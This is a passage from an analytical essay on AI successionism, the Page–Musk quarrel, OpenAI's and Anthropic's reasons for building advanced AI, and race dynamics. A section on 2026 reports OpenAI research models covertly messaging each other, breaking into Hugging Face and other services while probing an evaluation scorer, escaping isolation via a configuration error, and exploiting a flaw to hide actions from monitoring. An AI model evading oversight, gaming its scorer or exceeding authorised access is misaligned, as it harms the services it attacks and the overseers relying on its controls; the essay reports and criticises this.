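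In the interview he was more careful, and said that succession could turn out well or badly. He also gave separate reasons for welcoming it. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so he thinks explaining intelligence would be a great success. He also believes the universe is entering its fourth great stage, after stars, planets and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but in this new stage engineers will understand the minds they design and be able to change them. In his view, people can choose whether to see those minds as offspring or as strangers.

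This gives the future a direction and humanity a part in it, so it comes close to an eschatology, although it involves no god. The argument has a gap, because an enormous change can still be for the worse. It also describes present AI badly, since developers cannot yet interpret their own systems, and so for now they too are making minds they do not understand.

Patel accepted all four steps but objected that calling the machines part of humanity would not make them safe, because the Nazis were human too. Sutton answered that most people have never had much say over who controls governments or atom bombs, and that he is open to change because he considers the present state of the world "pretty bad". Patel replied that even a Russian tired of the tsar should have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it.

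Patel suggested treating AI as parents treat children, by giving it sound values without planning its whole life. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to give, and said that children always end up with values that seem strange to their grandparents. But human children start with much the same fears, appetites and affections as their parents, which limits how much their values differ. A machine may start with none of these, and its goal could be something like making the microscopic smiley faces in Yudkowsky's example, which would be worth nothing to anyone else.

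Sutton also said that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his four steps, because if succession is inevitable, people who would refuse it have no choice.

A successor might also have no experiences at all. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a civilisation full of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Wendland (2022), in *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a speech at a German Catholic congress, reported that almost none of the researchers who study the question expect present digital computers to become conscious. He also warned that people might mistake conscious machines for clever imitations and treat them accordingly. Sutton similarly thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that people should regard some of them more as citizens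 than as tools, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. These concerns are reasonable while nobody can tell whether a machine is conscious, but that uncertainty is also a strong argument against handing over the planet to machines, since people might not be able to take it back if they were wrong.

These beliefs about succession don't settle how fast AI should be built. If succession is inevitable, it will come at any speed, and a century of delay would hardly matter to the universe. Sutton opposes restraint for another reason, which is that he distrusts central control of people as much as of machines. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* describes him as favouring "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work together to their mutual benefit. Many people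 share his distrust of central control without expecting machines to succeed humanity.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Tegmark, who witnessed the quarrel, dates it to 18 July 2015, at a party that Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley, California. Over dinner, Page dismissed the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious as a distraction. After cocktails, he and Musk began a long debate by the pool, and a growing crowd gathered to listen. Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. He thought life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form. He worried mainly that paranoia would delay this future or that the military would take over AI. Musk kept asking how Page could be so sure that digital life would not destroy everything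 people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning that he treated some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times account by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), gives the same month and valley for the argument and adds that it happened by a fire pit. The reporters interviewed two of the guests, among others. In their version, Page expected humans to merge with machines, after which many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that if that happened, humanity was doomed, and he later called the insult "the last straw".

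*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an excerpt from Isaacson's biography of Musk, places the same argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party. Musk calls human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thinks this is sentimental and asks why machine consciousness would be any less valuable. When Page calls him a "specist", Musk replies that he is pro-human.

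The last account is Musk's own testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its nonprofit mission, and testified on 28 April 2026 as the first witness. According to The Ringer's *Elon Musk Takes the Stand for … Uh, Humanity?* (2026), Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all the humans, and Page "said, that will be fine as long as AI survives". The Ringer places the conversation at Page's home, while Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) mentions only a meeting in 2015.

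The argument probably took place in 2015. An eyewitness gives the exact day, and Rivlin (2025) also places it in that summer. Isaacson's order of events looks unreliable elsewhere too. He puts the only meeting of DeepMind's safety council before Musk's talk with President Obama in May 2015, whereas Metz and colleagues date the council's first meeting to 14 August. The date matters because Isaacson says the quarrel led Musk to try to stop Google from buying DeepMind, a sale that went through in January 2014. But Isaacson also says Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto and brought up the dangers of AI late at night. The two men may have had this argument several times, which would explain the different dates and settings.

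The versions differ more seriously over what Page believed. In Tegmark's account, Page expects a good outcome and never says that human extinction would be fine. That remark comes from Musk, who was suing a competitor and had a reason to present himself as humanity's defender. Page appears never to have described the quarrel in public. At a TED event, however, he praised Musk's wish to go to Mars "to back up humanity" as a worthy goal (Fortune, 2023), which fits badly with indifference to humanity.

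Page's insult, "speciesist", comes from the debate over animals, in which philosophers use "speciesism" to mean an unjustified preference for one's own species. Page has a point if machines can have experiences, because what a mind is made of seems a poor reason to ignore its suffering. His argument therefore depends on whether machines are conscious, so he could not really dismiss consciousness as a red herring. But even if machines deserve the same consideration as people, it doesn't follow that machines may replace people. A person can oppose killing humans without thinking that humans matter more than anyone else.

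Competition for talent among large companies is enough to explain what Page did about AI, whatever he believed about machines succeeding humanity. Metz and colleagues report that Google paid $44 million in 2012 to hire Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students after an auction against Baidu and others, and that Page wanted DeepMind after seeing its system play Atari games. Google also accepted two conditions that Facebook had refused, though Facebook had offered DeepMind's founders more money: the military would not use DeepMind's technology, and an independent board would oversee any AGI. The first condition matches the fear of a military takeover that Tegmark heard from Page. Even if Page wanted machines to succeed humanity, he was willing to accept limits on how that happened.

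Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Courthouse News reported that he was most animated when talking about Page. The quarrel may well have hurt him, but he had other reasons to want a rival laboratory. He had already lost his influence over DeepMind to Google and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) summary of his testimony, thought Google had all the money, computers and talent. He and Page stopped speaking around this time, and the reason Musk gave in his testimony was a common business dispute: he had recruited Sutskever from Google.

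### A church and a symposium

Levandowski's church, Way of the Future, was the most literal attempt to prepare for a handover to machines. He told Wired in 2017 that humans run the planet because they are smarter than other animals, so something much smarter would end up in charge. He wanted the transition to be peaceful and whatever took over to know who had helped it. As Wendland describes it, the founders would worship their god while reminding it that they had built it and expected some gratitude.

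The plan conveniently assumes that the god would reward the people who helped it. A machine that valued gratitude might do so, but it would probably treat people decently even without a church. If the machine cared nothing for humans, it would have no reason to reward those who flattered it.

Levandowski founded the church in 2015, took no salary as its head and obtained tax-exempt status. Its balance did not change between 2017 and its closing in 2021, so it seems to have neither raised nor spent money in those years. When he reopened it in 2023, he spoke of people who wanted a "spiritual connection" with AI. There is little sign that the church affected how fast anyone built AI. Levandowski's engineering career had already paid him well before he founded it.

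According to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025), the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella hosted about 100 AI experts, philosophers and researchers in June 2025 at a symposium called "Worthy Successor", held in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Faggella argues, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, that the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". His invitation said that the event concerned a "posthuman transition" and had little to do with AGI that serves people forever as a tool.

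Faggella answers some of the objections to Sutton by requiring a "worthy" successor, one that is conscious and can go on creating new kinds of value. He would therefore reject an empty Disneyland or a maker of smiley faces. Although he is a successionist, this condition also gives him a reason to slow down, because nobody yet knows how to build such a mind or recognise one. He told Wired that, if anything, his group favoured slower progress to make sure that AI was going in the right direction.

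People in the field were interested enough to attend a Sunday afternoon gathering about the idea, but the guest list doesn't show how many of them agreed with it. No survey appears to have measured how many AI researchers hold successionist views. In the 2024 survey on extinction, researchers estimated how likely it was, but their answers don't indicate whether any would welcome it. Tegmark says that digital utopianism has many prominent supporters, but he bases this on people he has met.

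### Musk's changes of position

Musk began to worry about AI in 2012, after he met Hassabis. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity would survive a catastrophe on Earth, and Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people there. Isaacson says Musk was silent for almost a minute and then invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it.

In October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He compared developers to the man in stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon, and suggested national or international regulation. The image illustrates overconfidence and is not evidence about Musk's religion. He acted on his warning for some months, pledging in January 2015 to fund research on AI safety and asking Obama in May to regulate the technology.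 Afterward he thought that Obama understood the danger but would do nothing about it.

Musk then set out to build AI himself. He and Altman founded OpenAI that year as a nonprofit that would share its software, on the theory that many competing systems would keep each other in check. But Metz and colleagues report that in late 2017 Musk planned to take control of OpenAI, turn it into a commercial operation and join it to his car company, Tesla. When the others resisted, he left.

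Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in March 2023. That month he also told Isaacson that he could not "just sit around and do nothing" and was starting an AI company, xAI. At its public launch in July, he said that he would press pause on superintelligence if he could, but did not think this was realistic. These positions are compatible, since a person may want everyone to stop and, failing that, want to be among the builders. But Musk also admitted to Isaacson that he was starting far behind OpenAI in chatbots, so a six-month pause would have held back his competitors and had little effect on him.

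Musk thought xAI would be safer because it would aim for a "maximum truth-seeking" AI that cared about understanding the universe. He expected such an AI to preserve humanity as an interesting part of the universe. That is weak protection, since scientists also dissect mice they find interesting. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in court he compared a superintelligence to a very smart child, whom parents cannot control once it grows up but can teach to be honest and good. Patel had made nearly the same comparison when arguing against Sutton. Musk shares more with the successionists than his story about Page suggests. He too expects machines that humans cannot control, and he told the jury that they could come as early as next year. He also founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, to achieve what he calls "AI-human symbiosis", and Page reportedly expected people to merge with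 machines.

Musk clearly differs from them in wanting human consciousness to continue. That wish has given him something like a sacred mission, which he cites to explain his work on Mars, Neuralink and xAI. Even Altman, while calling him a jerk, said in 2023, "I think he does really care". But rivalry would have led him to act in much the same way. He wanted to keep AI away from Page and then from Altman, and each time his solution was a laboratory in which he had a large say. OpenAI's lawyer accused him of "sour grapes", and Isaacson also describes him as resentful at being left out of the company he had helped to found.

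Musk's principles and interests conflicted at the trial. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told the jury the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. His rocket company, SpaceX, had recently bought xAI and was preparing to go public.

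In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development, and Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Musk's words moved back towards restraint, but he did not commit xAI to anything. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, which gave him a reason to agree that was unrelated to the future of consciousness.

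## OpenAI: Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and the case for building it first

Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever both treated the danger of superhuman machine intelligence as a reason to build it. In early 2015 Altman wrote that it was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December he co-founded OpenAI, which set out to develop it. Sutskever, who led the company's research, later left and started another company for the same purpose.

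### From a warning to a plan

Altman's sentence comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a post on his blog that closely follows the reasoning of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He argued that a machine might kill everybody without being evil, much as people wash their hands without ill will towards bacteria. He also wrote that progress might look slow for a while and then suddenly "go vertical". He asked how humanity could survive this and answered that it might not.

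In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked every government to regulate the technology. Regulators would watch what companies were able to build. Past a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers cut off from outside networks and have a person approve each round of the software's self-improvement. He was not optimistic that such rules would prevent anything except accidents. He also wanted them to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", so even his call for restraint would have allowed some developers to race.

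He described some good outcomes, though he did not think a good outcome was the default. People might copy themselves into computers and live forever, or the machine might become a "descendent of humanity". These hopes resemble Moravec's and nearly pass the content test for religion, but they take up two sentences of a post that is mostly about safeguards and funding.

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get start-up-like pay if it worked. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection drawn mostly from court exhibits,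 has the full message. Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation. This was almost two months before the party at which Tegmark saw Musk and Page quarrel, so that quarrel did not prompt the idea.

### Four premises

Altman's plan assumes that AGI is coming whatever anyone does, that it will be decisive, that the builder's intentions matter, and that OpenAI's intentions are better than its rivals'.

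In *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever again argued that superintelligence was inevitable, citing its enormous benefits, falling cost and rapidly growing number of builders. They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. This is a serious objection to a treaty like Yudkowsky's. But OpenAI was itself one of the new builders, and its success drew in others. After it released ChatGPT in November 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". OpenAI cannot fairly treat a race it intensified as evidence that the race was unavoidable. Altman's email also considered only whether AI can be stopped, although a delay of ten years might be possible and worth having.

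His comparison with the Manhattan Project is awkward here too. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb did so because they feared Germany would get one first. In late 1944 American investigators found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but nearly everyone on the project kept working.

The belief that the first superhuman machine will be decisive goes back to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. If that is true, a careful developer who builds one second may have no influence. But OpenAI's founders also said nearly the opposite. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes Altman as saying he thought it far more likely that many AIs would keep the occasional bad actor in check than that one AI would be a billion times more powerful than anything else. If Altman is right, it matters much less whether Google builds superhuman AI first.

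The same essay disputes the premise about intentions, objecting that Altman and Musk talked about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence "as if it were a microwave". If nobody knows how to control the machine, a kind owner is no safer than a cruel one, as Altman's remark about bacteria implies. Good intentions could still help indirectly, since a builder who cares about safety may spend longer on it. But that builder has to be willing to lose time, and OpenAI was founded to build such a machine before somebody else did.

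The founders soon doubted one another's intentions and could not agree on whom to trust with AGI. In June 2015 Altman proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other wealthy technologists decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" whenever the answer was not obvious. Two years later Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he was asking for a structure in which he could become the dictator. In the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* adds that, according to Brockman and Sutskever, Musk feared Hassabis might create such a dictatorship.

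Even if all four premises are true, a new competitor has a cost. Suppose that a newcomer has a chance *s* of winning the race, and that its victory would carry a risk of catastrophe lower by *a* than a victory by the present leader. Suppose also that its entry makes everybody hurry, which raises the risk by *h* whoever wins. Entering then reduces the total risk only if

*sa* > *h*.

If a newcomer has a 30% chance of winning, and its victory would make the risk of disaster ten percentage points lower than a rival's would, then joining the race does good only if the extra hurry adds less than three points to that risk. Nobody knows the real numbers. In his email, Altman considers the benefit of beating Google but does not mention the added risk from racing it.

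### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says it worries that the last stage of AGI development will become a race without time for safety. It therefore promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be that the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter also says that OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

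OpenAI has promised to help a competitor win under certain conditions, which few companies have done. But OpenAI itself judges whether those conditions hold, so it can easily avoid keeping the promise. It may decide that the rival is not careful enough or that OpenAI is ahead, and two evenly matched companies may each believe they are ahead until the race ends. The rival would also have to accept the help. OpenAI has apparently never acted on the promise.

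OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the Charter's clause as a protection against racing. It also cited a cap on shareholders' returns, meant to keep the company from being tempted to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles that do not include the clause. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could be just as useful, but it does not require OpenAI to give up the lead. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, so OpenAI had not openly withdrawn the promise.

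### Chants, an effigy and "magic intelligence in the sky"

In a 2013 blog post, Altman repeated a saying that successful people create companies, more successful people create countries and "the most successful people create religions". He had heard it from Qi Lu, then an executive at Microsoft, and did not know where it came from. Altman agreed with it, writing that the best founders are on a mission to create something closer to a religion, and that a company turns out to be the easiest way to do it.

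In "The Merge", a December 2017 blog post, Altman wrote that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. Humanity could either start up digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or find a way to merge with it. He thought the merge had already begun, since phones and social media shape what people do and feel. In November 2023, while explaining OpenAI's business strategy to the Financial Times, he said its products were only channels for a single one, "magic intelligence in the sky".

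Most of the stories about Sutskever come from unnamed sources. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that he had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at the company's 2022 holiday party. They also reported, citing two people familiar with the event, that he commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one that does not pursue its makers' goals, and burned it at a leadership retreat. In Hao's 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, he says the effigy represented an AGI that had seemed good but turned out to be deceitful, which OpenAI would have a duty to destroy. Hao also writes that he spoke of building a bunker for the scientists before releasing AGI, and that one unnamed researcher told her Sutskever was among those who expected a literal rapture.

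The slogan itself is documented. Jan Leike, who ran a team on controlling superintelligence with Sutskever, publicly told his colleagues to learn to "feel the AGI" when he left in May 2024, meaning that they should take their work more seriously. If Hao's sources are right, OpenAI was more like a religion by the function test than Levandowski's church ever was, because it had a shared mission, a chant and a fire. The researcher's remark about a rapture is much weaker evidence, because it is one person's opinion of what somebody else believes. The reported burning dramatised an ordinary engineering worry, that a machine may pass its tests and still be dangerous, and if it committed the company to anything, it was to restraint.

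### The dismissal and what followed

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever voted to dismiss him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal, and Altman returned within days.

The evidence about Altman's dismissal mostly concerns trust, although many people described it as a battle between believers in speed and believers in caution. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo accusing him of a pattern of lying. According to OpenAI's 2024 summary, a law firm's review found that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI had an interest in that finding,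 but it fits Sutskever's testimony. The clearest expression of doctrine came from the board member Helen Toner, who told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Hardly any of the staff agreed, but they also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* attributes complaints about safety to both men, but only Leike had said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that there was no proven playbook for the path to AGI, and that practical experience would help guide the work.

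A month later Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to make only one product, a safe superintelligence. They promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 investors valued the company at $32 billion, although it had no product to sell. Sutskever had in effect repeated the reasoning behind OpenAI's founding in 2015, with OpenAI now among the companies he might beat. At first he meant to release nothing until superintelligence was ready, but in November 2025 he told Patel that he saw more value in introducing the public to powerful AI gradually.

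Altman, meanwhile, became calmer about the same forecast. In his essay "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), he wrote that the takeoff had already started and that humanity was close to superintelligence. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT was in some respects "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived". *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and robots to take over building AI infrastructure. He still called for a solution to the control problem, but he expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Altman's essay ends with something like a prayer that humanity may pass "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence.

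### The break-in at Hugging Face and the pauses of 2026

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began reinforcement-learning runs for several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of these experiments it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, but a message board emerged among them anyway. One of the models then drove the break-in at Hugging Face in July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. In 2015 Altman had recalled learning as a student at Stanford that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

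Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. On 18 August the company said it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models improved, not simply a reaction to the breach.

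Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had written that rule in advance, which supports the view that it acted from doctrine. But it also acknowledges that it first paused some uses of its frontier models immediately after the incident. Altman had believed in the danger for eleven years without, as far as is known, halting training because of it, and the change in July was that his company's models had broken into other people's computers.

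By mid-September, Altman was publicly supporting a slower pace, after Amodei had called for one. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he also thought the drawbacks of slowing down were worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

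OpenAI paused a second time on about 20 September, when it stopped training its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error earlier that month to gain limited access to the internet. About a week later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised. OpenAI shelved Astra before any known harm to the public, so this decision is the best evidence that it would hold back a product because of a warning.

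The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, though it announced this only on 23 October. In the meantime it had set teams of agents to break out of their own test environments. Some reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

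OpenAI also barred internet access during the training of its frontier models, but only after its models had got out. In 2015, Altman had asked governments to require something similar.

At the end of November Altman and Brockman went further, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, while insisting it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they would base capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and require developers to prove their safeguards before passing each one. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

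That commitment is hard to reconcile with the 2015 email, because OpenAI's refusal to build AGI would save nobody if someone else built it anyway. The two are consistent if every leading laboratory makes the same promise, which is what OpenAI asked for. Altman had also once listed a machine descendant among the good outcomes, but according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he and Brockman now strongly disagreed with any gradual handover to AI, and Altman said he did not want to be a Labrador. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it absurd that the head of one of the biggest laboratories should worry about the speed of AI as if nobody could do anything about it, and noted that Altman's statement came hours after Anthropic had announced a delay of its own.

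### Mission and money

OpenAI's grand mission also helped it recruit researchers and raise money. In 2015 Google could easily outbid OpenAI for researchers, and Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. Altman could offer recruits a chance to help save the world in addition to a salary. The size of the mission also helped to justify raising so much money. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Musk rejected an initial target of $100 million as hopeless next to Google's spending and wanted to announce $1 billion. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others.

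Altman still uses the mission in this way. In the 2026 principles he says OpenAI's "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity" is why it buys huge amounts of computing power despite its relatively small revenue. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* treats this as a rationale for business decisions, and notes that he promises to spread access to AI among the public without proposing that many companies should provide it. OpenAI could therefore decentralise power, in his sense, while remaining at the centre.

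Where OpenAI's mission and financial interests conflicted over the company's structure, the financial interests mostly prevailed. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman saying in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". OpenAI now has shareholders with uncapped returns, although a nonprofit foundation keeps formal control. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the statements year by year and found that in 2024 the company cut nearly everything, including the mention of safety, and kept one sentence about benefiting all of humanity. The shorter wording matches the opening of OpenAI's Charter, so the cut alone proves little. The removal of the cap on returns matters more, because OpenAI had described the cap as a guard against recklessness.

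The pauses are the main evidence against the commercial explanation. They caused what OpenAI called "great cost and delays", and a company interested only in the next quarter might have risked another break-in instead. But another break-in would also have been expensive, since OpenAI would have had to reassure customers while governments were watching. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* argues that Altman says what he believes and has been consistent since 2015. That is largely true of what he says about the danger. His sincerity does not weaken the commercial explanation, because his belief that OpenAI should build advanced AI first has never required him to choose a smaller company.

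## Anthropic: building what its founders fear

In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They feared that AI could cause a catastrophe and decided that people with this fear should help build it. Yudkowsky shares their fear but concludes that nobody should build it. He and Anthropic's founders disagree about whether a careful company can improve the outcome by taking part.

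### The argument of 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) opens by forecasting a more than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. The forecast draws on "scaling laws", which several of the future founders worked out in 2019 and which predict how much a model improves when its developers add computing power and data. OpenAI used about 250 times more computing power to train GPT-3 than GPT-2, and the founders guessed that the largest training runs would grow another thousandfold in five years. They also admitted that nearly everyone who had claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong, and that their own work might bias them.

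The company then argues that nobody knows how to train a very powerful AI so that it reliably behaves well. A chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and people may likewise fail to spot harmful decisions by a machine smarter than they are. Competition could make this worse by pushing companies or countries to use systems they cannot trust.

Yudkowsky could accept all of that. Anthropic differs from him in claiming that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models. It gives four reasons. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Anthropic's technique of having a model criticise its own answers against written principles. Researchers need to see how problems change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them can prove it. Outside access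 is not enough for much of this work, so someone who puts safety first has to train such models.

That somebody need not be a new competitor. Safety researchers could work inside existing companies, as the founders had done at OpenAI, or governments could force companies to admit outsiders. Amodei now wants every leading company to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. If outsiders can get that access, the case for founding another developer is weaker than it looked in 2023, although evaluators cannot decide what a company trains.

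Anthropic also said what it would do if it had misjudged how hard AI safety is. If safety is easy, its work mostly brings AI's benefits sooner. If safety is hard but solvable, its research could prevent a disaster. If safety is practically impossible, its job is to prove this and help persuade the world to stop. It said developers should assume they may be in the worst case until there is enough evidence otherwise.

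Anthropic has said what evidence would count against its position, which makes that position less like a creed than Yudkowsky's early faith in superintelligence was. But the company also warned that signs of the worst case might be sudden and hard to spot, because a machine that deceives its testers looks much like one that behaves well. The evidence that should make Anthropic stop might therefore come too late.

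### Does a careful competitor make the race worse?

Anthropic's early decisions suggest that being first was not its only aim. It recognised from the start that research meant to make AI safer might speed up dangerous AI, and it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it for safety research. It released Claude only after the best public models had nearly caught up.

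Anthropic later gave up this restraint. A critical post on the effective altruists' forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The releases are public, but outsiders cannot easily check what the leaders said in private.

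In a set of notes titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak finds the company's 2023 argument unpersuasive because it leaves out incentives. In Matuschak's view, the founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, and Anthropic did not explain why they would resist or discuss how other laboratories would respond to its existence.

Amodei answered the second point in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company makes responsible practices attractive to its rivals. When recruits turn down other offers because of something responsible Anthropic does, he asks them to tell the other companies why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

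The argument adds a term to the condition for OpenAI's entry to reduce the total risk, *sa* > *h*, in which the gain from a possibly safer winner has to exceed the risk from extra hurry. Let *b* be the reduction in risk when rivals copy the newcomer's good practices. Entry then helps if

*sa* + *b* > *h*.

With the same figures as for OpenAI, *sa* is three percentage points. If imitation removes another two, entry does good as long as the extra hurry adds less than five. A company with no chance of winning could also help if imitation removes more than the hurry adds (*b* > *h*).

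However, *b* and *h* probably rise together. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on its rivals, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that the method still works for a company that is not in front, though less powerfully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that if Anthropic could improve its rivals' conduct from second place, it did not have to race for the lead, and that by racing it induces others to race too. He also considers the practices Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate".

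Some evidence supports *b*. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators, and OpenAI quickly promised the same. Nobody has measured *h*, so it is hard to accept or reject Amodei's claim that Anthropic's record validates the strategy.

### The ties to effective altruism

Much of Anthropic's early money came from people close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, one of EA's largest donors, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, then EA's most famous supporter, led a round of $580 million the next year. A jury later convicted him of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

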